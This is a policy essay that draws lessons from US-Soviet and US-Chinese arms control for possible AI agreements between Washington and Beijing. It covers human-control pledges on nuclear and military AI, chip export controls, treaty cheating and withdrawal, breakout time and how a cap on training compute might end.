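Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that Nunn co-founded, says rivalry has derailed official US-Chinese engagement on nuclear security. Yet in July 2026, NTI and two Chinese organisations again brought together experts from both countries, at the centre outside Beijing that the two governments opened ten years earlier (NTI, 2026).

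## What the United States and China have agreed with each other

The United States and China have never signed a bilateral treaty limiting a weapon. They have exchanged pledges, opened crisis lines and begun arms control talks that Beijing broke off. They have agreed on much less than the United States and the Soviet Union did, but their record is a better guide to what China might accept on AI.

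### Why China stayed out of the nuclear limits

When Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first limits on their nuclear arms in 1972, China had no missile that could reach the American mainland. By the 1990s it had about 20. Chinese officials have long argued that the countries with the big arsenals should cut first. In 1982 they told the UN that China would join disarmament talks once the superpowers had stopped testing and making nuclear weapons and had halved their stockpiles. As the superpowers moved towards cuts of that size, China changed its demand from halving to "drastic" reductions.

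In June 2020, American officials at talks with Russia in Vienna set out Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph of them. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, replied that China would happily join the next day if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew this wouldn't happen.

China still has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, gives estimates of more than 600 for China and more than 5,000 each for the other two. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China was on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. A limit that suits all three countries is hard to find. If each halved its stockpile, China would have about 300 warheads and the others about 2,500 each. A common ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 deployed warheads would not constrain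 China for years. AI has the same problem. Equal percentage cuts would preserve America's roughly 16-to-one advantage in computing power, while a ceiling high enough for American companies would hardly restrict Chinese ones.

Chinese strategists have also relied on secrecy. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, argued in 2013 that China's small force deterred an attack because no attacker could be sure of destroying all of it. If an attacker knows where every missile is and has a 96% chance of destroying each one, it has about a 44% chance of destroying an entire force of 20. With a force of 1,000, about 40 missiles should survive, more than enough to devastate the attacker in return. The same disclosure could therefore take away a small nuclear power's deterrent while doing little to weaken a large one's.

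This argument has weakened as China's arsenal has grown. In 2021 American researchers also found about 300 new silos in commercial satellite images of China's deserts. The sites are therefore no secret, although China may want to hide which silos are full. American critics suspect that Beijing now avoids limits because it wants to catch up. Its behaviour fits both explanations, since a country would keep inspectors out whether it feared a first strike or wanted time to build.

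China prefers promises about how nuclear weapons will be used to limits on how many a country can have. On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, it pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. It offered the other four recognised nuclear powers a draft treaty on no first use in 1994 and promoted the idea again in July 2024. The United States has refused because it wants to be able to use nuclear weapons first to protect its allies, and because it can't verify such a pledge. China's practice of storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles was better evidence of its intentions than the pledge was. But the Pentagon believes China has now loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos, and some may be ready to fire quickly.

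China has accepted numerical limits and inspections elsewhere. In 1997 it agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to cap the troops each kept within 100 kilometres of their borders, and to allow inspections. It has also received hundreds of inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These agreements applied the same rules to all their members and did not affect China's nuclear deterrent.

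American and Chinese officials held one round of arms control talks in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China suspended planning for another because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. The State Department complained that China was copying Russia by refusing to discuss arms control while other disputes continued. The Soviet Union had once been more willing to separate arms control from other disputes. In May 1972 it went ahead with the Nixon summit two weeks after the United States mined the harbours of its ally North Vietnam.

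Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, nine months after New START expired. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date and did not mention talks on reductions. Kang reports that Xi called for a world without nuclear weapons and proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism. He thus supported abolition as a distant goal and some fairly easy first steps, but not the numerical limits needed in between.

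### The 1998 promise about targets

In Beijing on 27 June 1998, Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised not to aim their countries' long-range nuclear missiles at each other. That May, The Washington Times had reported a CIA estimate that 13 of China's 18 long-range missiles were pointed at American cities. China had wanted both countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Clinton would not agree to that, but he had already exchanged a promise about targets with Russia in 1994.

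A missile's target is stored as computer data, so American crews could set their missiles to fall in the open ocean and restore the wartime targets within minutes, perhaps seconds. Neither government could inspect the other's computers to check. The promise not to target each other changed even less in China, where crews generally kept missiles without fuel or warheads, and preparing them would have taken much longer than aiming them.

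The promise did have one practical benefit, because an American missile launched by accident would probably land in the sea. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, warned that a Russian missile launched by accident might automatically switch back to its wartime target, so the benefit depended on software that outsiders had never seen.

In June 1998 the United States and China agreed not to target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China suspended arms control talks in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade by mistake, but as far as anyone could tell, both countries kept to the agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers made a similar statement in 2000 and repeated it in January 2022. None of these commitments included a way to verify that the countries were complying.

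A promise about how an army uses AI has much the same weakness. An operator might change an agent's instructions or permissions as quickly as a missile crew can restore a target, and the machine would look the same from outside.

### Human control of nuclear weapons and military AI

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment, and in May a State Department official had urged China and Russia to do the same.

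Two years later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a broader understanding between Trump and Xi. The two governments' accounts of it differ more than their accounts of what was agreed in Lima.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What humans must control | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military operations, according to Bessent |
| American account | A White House summary of the meeting | A television interview the next day |
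| Chinese account | A government summary that made the same point | AI should always remain under human control, with no mention of armies |
| Joint text | None | None |
| Way to check | None | None announced |

VOA notes that no written statement from the Shenzhen talks included the military understanding. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times (2026), Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, which could refer to weapons or equally to chatbots.

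Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the order that starts a campaign. Neither government has said whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, a question raised in Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

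Xi may have agreed to something narrower than Bessent described, or he may have agreed to all of it but preferred not to publish it. China is willing to make written statements about military AI with other countries. El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, describes a joint statement in which China and the Netherlands supported multilateral rules for military AI and a role for the UN. But supporting future international rules commits China's army to much less than the promise Bessent described.

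### What an unverifiable pledge can do

A pledge that nobody can check works best when neither side would gain much by breaking it. The Lima pledge nearly meets that condition. If China let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons, the United States would be in more danger but would gain little by doing the same.

Kydd's model shows how much this matters. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, breaking the pledge alone is worth 3, and both sides breaking it is worth 2. If keeping the pledge while the rival breaks it is worth 1.9, the state should keep it as long as it thinks its rival is more than about 9% likely to keep it too. On a battlefield, where the side with faster machines might win, keeping the pledge alone could be worth 0, which would raise the threshold to two-thirds.

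The broader Shenzhen pledge is therefore harder to keep. Kitsch Liao told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. An army that pauses for human approval loses some of that speed, and it can't see whether the other side is pausing too.

Even with nuclear weapons, countries face some temptation to automate. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, to ensure it could retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, though officers still took part in the decision. A country with a smaller arsenal has more reason to fear such an attack, so it might want more automation.

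An unverifiable pledge can still help people inside a government who already agree with it. An officer who objects to an automated system can cite Xi in China or the president in the United States. In December 2024 Congress wrote into the annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. Legislators were already working on that text before the Lima summit, so the pledge did not cause it. But a domestic law imposes a duty on officials, unlike a line in a summit summary.

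A pledge could reassure people without changing much. A human could count as "involved" with only ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation. Liao warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

The two militaries could make the pledge somewhat more informative without opening their systems to inspection. Each could describe who must approve an AI-assisted strike, what that person sees and how long they have to decide. The other side couldn't confirm all of it, but it could ask why an exercise or a published manual seemed to contradict the description. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to The Straits Times.

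### The AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, which began in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials represented the United States, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format under Biden.

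Under Trump, AI became part of a series of trade summits. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the two meetings, along with tariff cuts and a longer trade truce.

The September summit produced an AI dialogue as well as the incident channel, but the two governments call the dialogue by different names. Berkowitz reported that the White House calls it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, called it an "intergovernmental dialogue", the name Beijing had used for the Geneva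 talks.

It is also unclear how many times they have met. China's commerce ministry counts an exchange between Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent during the September trade talks as the first session, according to Global Times. Yeni Şafak reports that the American side expected the first talks in November.

The larger disagreement is about what the dialogue is for. On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump said that he did not want to govern AI jointly with Xi because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported the remark in *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*.

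A more ambitious agenda appeared in Chinese state media that week. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by the state broadcaster's Yuyuan Tantian account, proposed that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The article also called for more countries to take part. It cited Chinese negotiators, but it isn't an official statement of China's position.

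This agenda doesn't fit the usual description of China as preferring principles to detailed rules. Deadlines and consequences for failing to report would make the incident channel much stronger than the one-sentence versions the governments have published. They would apply mostly to American companies at first, because those companies run the most capable models and had the known break-ins of 2026. Beijing might be less keen on these rules once Chinese agents caused similar trouble.

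On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next session as planned for that month. Taiwan's UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have published an account of the meeting, so it may have taken place quietly, been delayed or not happened.

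### Chip controls and accusations of copying

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. In August 2025 Trump let Nvidia sell China more chips in return for 15% of the revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *News Analysis* (2025). By November 2026 China could buy, with a licence, chips up to Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of them because they wanted to build up their own industry.

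On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries without importing the chips. The rule followed smuggling allegations involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre operator. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

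China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that the remote-access rule was an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). China can respond with controls of its own, because it dominates the supply of rare earths and several other minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Gulf News reports that Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. The proposal might be retaliation, but it could also keep dangerous tools away from criminals, which both governments want.

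American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress that month. Companies often distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. No agreement between the two governments forbids this.

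These accusations still affect what the governments could agree on. A company that thinks Chinese developers are copying its model will be reluctant to give Chinese testers access to it. But distillation might be a fairly easy subject for a first bargain, because American companies can see suspicious requests on their own servers. If Beijing promised to stop its companies from using fraudulent accounts, Washington could partly check the promise without sending anyone to China, though accounts routed through other countries would make it harder to know whom to blame.

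### Whether the controls help or hinder an agreement

People who see the controls as leverage can point out that Beijing wants easier access to advanced chips, which only Washington can give. This was already one of Xi's main demands in 2025. Alicia García Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, says stopping the spiral of additional controls is very important for China. They can also cite a nuclear precedent. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they came back, and the INF Treaty removed the missiles on both sides.

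NATO's missiles worked as leverage partly because the United States was willing to give them up. It is much less clear that Washington would relax chip controls in return for an AI agreement. Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times that easy access to advanced chips would help the Chinese army compete with the American one. If the controls are meant to prevent that, a promise from Beijing about AI safety doesn't remove the reason for them. Trump has shown that he is willing to relax the controls, but in 2025 he did so in return for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

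Beijing also has to consider whether any relief would last. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the same Straits Times report, expects Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter chip controls. If the Chinese government disclosed where its data centres were in return for chips, the United States could cut off the chips a year later and would still know the locations.

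The controls also give China more to lose from this kind of disclosure, because they give it a reason to hide smuggled chips and make its shortage of computing power more sensitive. They also encourage China to make its own chips. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips it designed, according to Gulf News, and DeepSeek is reportedly using chips from Huawei. If this continues, a register of chips from a few foreign suppliers will cover less of China's AI industry each year, and the United States will have less to offer.

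Still, the controls have not prevented the two governments from talking. They were already in force during the Geneva talks and when Biden and Xi met in Lima, and China went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after the November rule. So the controls seem compatible with broad pledges and an incident channel, neither of which requires China to reveal much. But the controls are probably a serious obstacle to any agreement that requires inspectors or an honest count of chips.

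Rented computing power might be the best place to use the controls as leverage. Washington could let Chinese companies rent advanced chips in a third country again if the data centre recorded their computing use and both governments could check the records. Neither side would have to admit inspectors to its territory, and the host could cut off a customer that broke the rules. Chinese companies would worry about exposing their work, and American critics would object to giving them the computing power at all. Trump and Xi could raise this arrangement when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

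## Cheating, withdrawal and expiry

Perkovich observes in *No Losers* that Russia has tended to cheat on arms control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. Inspectors may catch cheating, but they can't prevent a government from withdrawing with proper notice. An AI agreement would have to withstand both cheating and withdrawal.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Around 1979 Soviet crews began building an early-warning radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required such radars to be along the border and face outward, but this one was about 750 kilometres from the border and faced across Soviet territory. An American satellite photographed it in the summer of 1983. Soviet officials said it would track spacecraft, which the treaty permitted.

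The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in 1984 but continued to comply with it. In 1987 the Soviet government let three members of Congress walk through the unfinished radar building, and in 1988 the United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October 1989, and crews took the radar down. Its planners had probably chosen the site to save money, since radars in the far north would have had to be built on permafrost.

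The United States took about four years to notice the radar and another six to get an admission. It could wait because the radar was still unfinished and would not have changed the military balance by itself.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles started at a range of 500 kilometres, but the treaty let a country test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained how Russia had used this exception to develop a banned missile, the 9M729. Russian crews flew it well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flew the same missile shorter distances from a mobile one, so neither test looked illegal on its own.

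American officials date the first tests to about 2008. They raised the matter with Moscow in 2013 and made it public in 2014, but Russia denied the accusation. By early 2017 it had begun deploying the missile. The Trump administration withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and tested a ground-launched cruise missile that month. Inspections could not have settled the dispute, because they had ended in 2001 and covered only declared sites.

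Perkovich argues that cheating may point to a problem both parties should fix, such as a shift in the military balance since they signed. Russia may have thought the INF Treaty had such a problem, since China and other countries near Russia were free to build the missiles it had given up. This doesn't excuse Russia for cheating in secret, because it could have left the treaty with six months' notice. But an AI agreement would be safer if a party that came to dislike the terms could ask to renegotiate them.

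### Leaving the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, though Russia had been complying with it. The treaty allowed withdrawal if "extraordinary events" had endangered a country's supreme interests, and President George W. Bush said the treaty kept Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and "rogue" states.

At first the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty seemed to do little harm. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but signed a new treaty on warhead numbers with Bush before it took effect. The day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin unveiled several weapons designed to get past missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

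The United States later left the nuclear deal with Iran too, although Iran was complying. According to Perkovich, many countries now doubt that Washington is a trustworthy partner. Chinese negotiators would have reason to worry about what they would be left with if a new president withdrew from an AI agreement, and better verification would not remove that worry.

### The biological weapons programme

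The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the convention and then expanded its own germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that also made civilian vaccines and drugs. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

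In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some prominent American scientists found plausible for years. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev in private, partly to protect the rest of their diplomacy with him. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992. The three countries then agreed to visit each other's sites, but the visits stopped within a few years, before any foreigner had seen the Russian military's own laboratories.

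This is the worst precedent for an AI agreement that relies on promises. It should also lower expectations that whistleblowers will expose cheating. If 30,000 people had each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of telling the West in a given year, about three a year would have done so. But more than 14 years passed before a senior insider came forward.

Some Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but he had no accepted way to prove it. Without verification, the ban failed to reassure either the Americans or the Soviets, who were themselves cheating.

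Finke notes that no country has ever used the convention's right to withdraw on three months' notice. A government that can cheat without being detected does not need to withdraw.

### New START from 2011 to 2026

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Talks began in 2009 and the treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Quincy Institute. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and have at most 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

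Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the covered warheads inside. The governments exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. By early 2023, they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications.

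Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. The two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired, and the terms allowed no further extension. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let inspectors back, claiming that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February 2023. According to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), he argued that the trust in which the two countries had signed such treaties no longer existed. Russia still promised to respect the limits. Washington called the suspension legally invalid, then stopped sending its own lists and notifications.

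After more than four years without inspections, American intelligence could still rule out a large Russian violation but not a small one. The US government's report on 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, found that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The government also had "high confidence" that there was no large-scale violation, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*.

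In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Trump first said this sounded like a good idea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) reports that by January he was saying, "If it expires, it expires." He turned the offer down on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty ended, and called for a "new, improved and modernized" treaty.

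American officials argued that the treaty was out of date. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026", according to RFE/RL. The United States has to deter Russia and China at once, and New START limited the American response to China's build-up. This is a serious argument against another long bilateral treaty, but a weaker one against a single extra year, because China would probably have added about 100 warheads in that time.

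### What both sides have done since

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would hold its forces steady if the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force has said it could again put several warheads on each of its land-based missiles if ordered to. Those missiles once carried three warheads each and now carry one, so fully loading all 400 would add 800 warheads.

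Diplomacy has produced little. The United States says it gave Russia and China detailed proposals in 2026. Xi and Putin criticised Washington in May for letting the treaty lapse, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). The day after the Shenzhen summit in November, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said he saw no reason to expect the promised dialogue on nuclear risks soon. He also wanted any agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies.

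Xi's statement at the summit left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out. But Trump told Fox News that same morning that the Chinese had asked him to give up 2,000 weapons, so Beijing may not have dropped the demand. By December there were still no negotiations in any format, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

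### Whether habits of verification last

Although their relationship has broken down, Washington and Moscow still carry out several Cold War risk-reduction measures, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. They notify each other of missile launches, and their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres remain open. China has no launch-notification agreement with the United States, but it gave advance notice of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

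The inspections and the exchange of lists ended. They revealed far more than launch notices do, and they were part of New START, so Putin could stop both with one decision. The launch notices rest on a separate agreement from 1988. If the United States and China ever agree to limit AI, they should therefore put incident reports and notices of large training runs in a separate agreement, which could continue after the limit ended.

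Perkovich quotes an old complaint that governments can get arms control only when relations are so good that they don't need it. He thinks pursuing restraint can also improve relations. New START partly supports the complaint, because more than 300 inspections did not keep relations from collapsing. But the inspections gave each side good information about the other's weapons for nine years, and some of it stayed useful after they ended.

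### Breakout time

Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement fast enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. Let A be the time the violator needs to gain the advantage, D the time its rival needs to detect the violation, and R the time the rival needs to respond. Breakout fails if

D + R < A

Negotiators can lengthen the time a cheater needs to gain an advantage, or shorten the time the other side needs to detect the cheating and respond. The 2015 deal with Iran removed centrifuges, which lengthened the time Iran needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

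For AI, A could be short. At full speed, 100,000 hidden H100 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. The commission that handled complaints under the ABM Treaty normally met twice a year, so a violator could start such a run after one meeting and finish it before the next.

How much the violator gains depends on how prepared its rival is. Suppose the rival detects the run after two months, takes a month to decide, and starts an equal run on chips it already has. It finishes three months behind. If it first has to build a data centre, it would finish seven to 15 months behind, based on the construction times Finke cites: four months for the fastest completed frontier data centre, and 12 months for the fastest planned one using a gigawatt of power.

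For years, Chinese developers have been about seven months behind American ones, so a three-month lead is not obviously decisive. It might become decisive if the new model could speed up AI research, because the lead could then grow.

Keeping spare chips ready would shorten the time needed to respond. After the 1963 test ban, the United States similarly kept its laboratories ready to resume atmospheric tests, because the Soviet test series of 1961 had caught it unprepared. But chips kept for a response could also be used to cheat, so each side would worry about the other's reserve.

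### Slow treaties and fast algorithms

Nuclear diplomacy usually took years. The last column of the table shows how much the computing needed for a given AI ability would fall over the same period if algorithms improved threefold a year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites.

| Measure | Proposed | In operation | Time | Fall in computing needed, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | April 1962 | August 1963 | 1 year 4 months | 4-fold |
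| New START | April 2009 | February 2011 | 1 year 10 months | 8-fold |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | 1968 | May 1972 | About 4 years | 80-fold |
| Atmospheric test ban | April 1959 | October 1963 | 4 years 6 months | 140-fold |
| First missile limits | January 1967 | October 1972 | 5 years 8 months | 500-fold |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | June 1988 | 6 years 6 months | 1,300-fold |
| START | May 1982 | December 1994 | 12 years 7 months | 1,000,000-fold |

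Nobody should expect such a rate to hold for 12 years, and a model that needs less computing is not necessarily more capable. But at the highest estimate, 60-fold a year, the computing needed would fall more than 200-fold in the time the hotline took. If a government proposed a limit on training runs and negotiated it at the pace of the 1970s, the limit would have lost its meaning by the time anyone signed.

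Diplomacy can also move faster than the table suggests, since most of those years passed while one side or the other did not want an agreement. Negotiators finished the test ban in ten days once Khrushchev wanted it, partly because they had the previous year's draft to work from. The INF Treaty was ready about ten months after Gorbachev agreed to negotiate it separately from other disputes. Governments can therefore save time by preparing before both sides want an agreement.

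Barnett lists preparations that would not slow AI development. Governments could find out where existing chips are, require new chips to report their location, and make companies disclose what their models can do. They could also pay for monitoring devices that would withstand attack by a hostile state. The United States could begin most of this without China. Barnett would also prefer small buyers to rent computing power rather than own chips, because rented chips stay in large data centres that are easy to track. The American rule of November 2026 instead pushes Chinese companies towards owning their chips.

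Preparation can also be wasted, as when the 1958 Geneva scientists' agreement on detecting nuclear tests collapsed within months. Work on AI monitoring could be wasted too if only one side designs it, which is a reason for the United States and China to test devices jointly.

### Options that disappear with delay

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make AI harder to restrain and rates how easily governments could reverse each one. Three of the four he considers reversible are political: companies gaining too much influence, states refusing inspection, and states lacking the nerve to enforce the rules. He thinks it would be difficult to track down chips that have already spread, and almost impossible to undo progress in algorithms or withdraw a dangerous model once somebody has trained it.

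A trained model is hard to withdraw because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. INF inspectors could watch a missile burn, but the files of the largest openly released models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments that acted after a dangerous model existed would have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere.

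If Barnett is right, waiting for political will is harmful, because technical options lost in the meantime would not return even if the will did. However, his ratings are one researcher's judgement, and he works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt. He also concedes that nobody can say where the points of no return are, so a government can't be sure that it still has time or that it needs to act this year. That uncertainty is a reason to start with preparations that require little sacrifice and leave the more burdensome limits for later.

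### How an AI limit would end

Governments would be more willing to accept a limit on AI if they knew how it would end. Finke considers a hypothetical cap on training compute signed by NATO's members and China. He surveyed arms control and environmental treaties for a precedent and found none that specified the conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mainly set out what happens if a member wants to leave.

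A fixed end date for the cap is easy to verify, but the date may arrive before anyone has made AI safe, and companies would spend the last months preparing to race. The parties could instead lift the cap after a period without serious AI incidents. But somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident, and a quiet period under the cap would not show that larger models were safe. The parties could also ask a council of experts whether the danger had fallen enough. That would probably be the most accurate test, but governments might not accept an answer they disliked.

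Finke recommends a five-year term. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

He chose a four-month notice period because a country outside the agreement might build a large data centre that quickly, and the members would need time to stay ahead of it. This is shorter than the six months required by START and the ABM Treaty, though longer than the three required by New START. However, a member that had prepared in secret could announce its withdrawal and begin a large run almost as soon as the four months ended. A longer period would protect members better from one another but worse from an outsider.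 The agreement could avoid this trade-off by requiring a departing member to keep admitting inspectors until its notice expired.

Finke's plan is also weak if the governments can't agree, because the cap can then lapse, as New START did when Trump let the date pass. The agreement could instead keep the cap until both sides voted to relax it, but then the country that was ahead could refuse for as long as the cap protected its lead. A short automatic extension with continued monitoring might be an acceptable compromise.

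Finke would raise the cap gradually, since ending it suddenly would let developers use several years of accumulated chips and ideas at once. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations takes about ten doublings, so at one doubling every six months, the increase would take five years. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the effective size of the largest permitted run would grow about twelvefold a year, which may be too fast for testers to keep up with. The governments could make the steps smaller and require each new generation of models to pass agreed tests before the next step.
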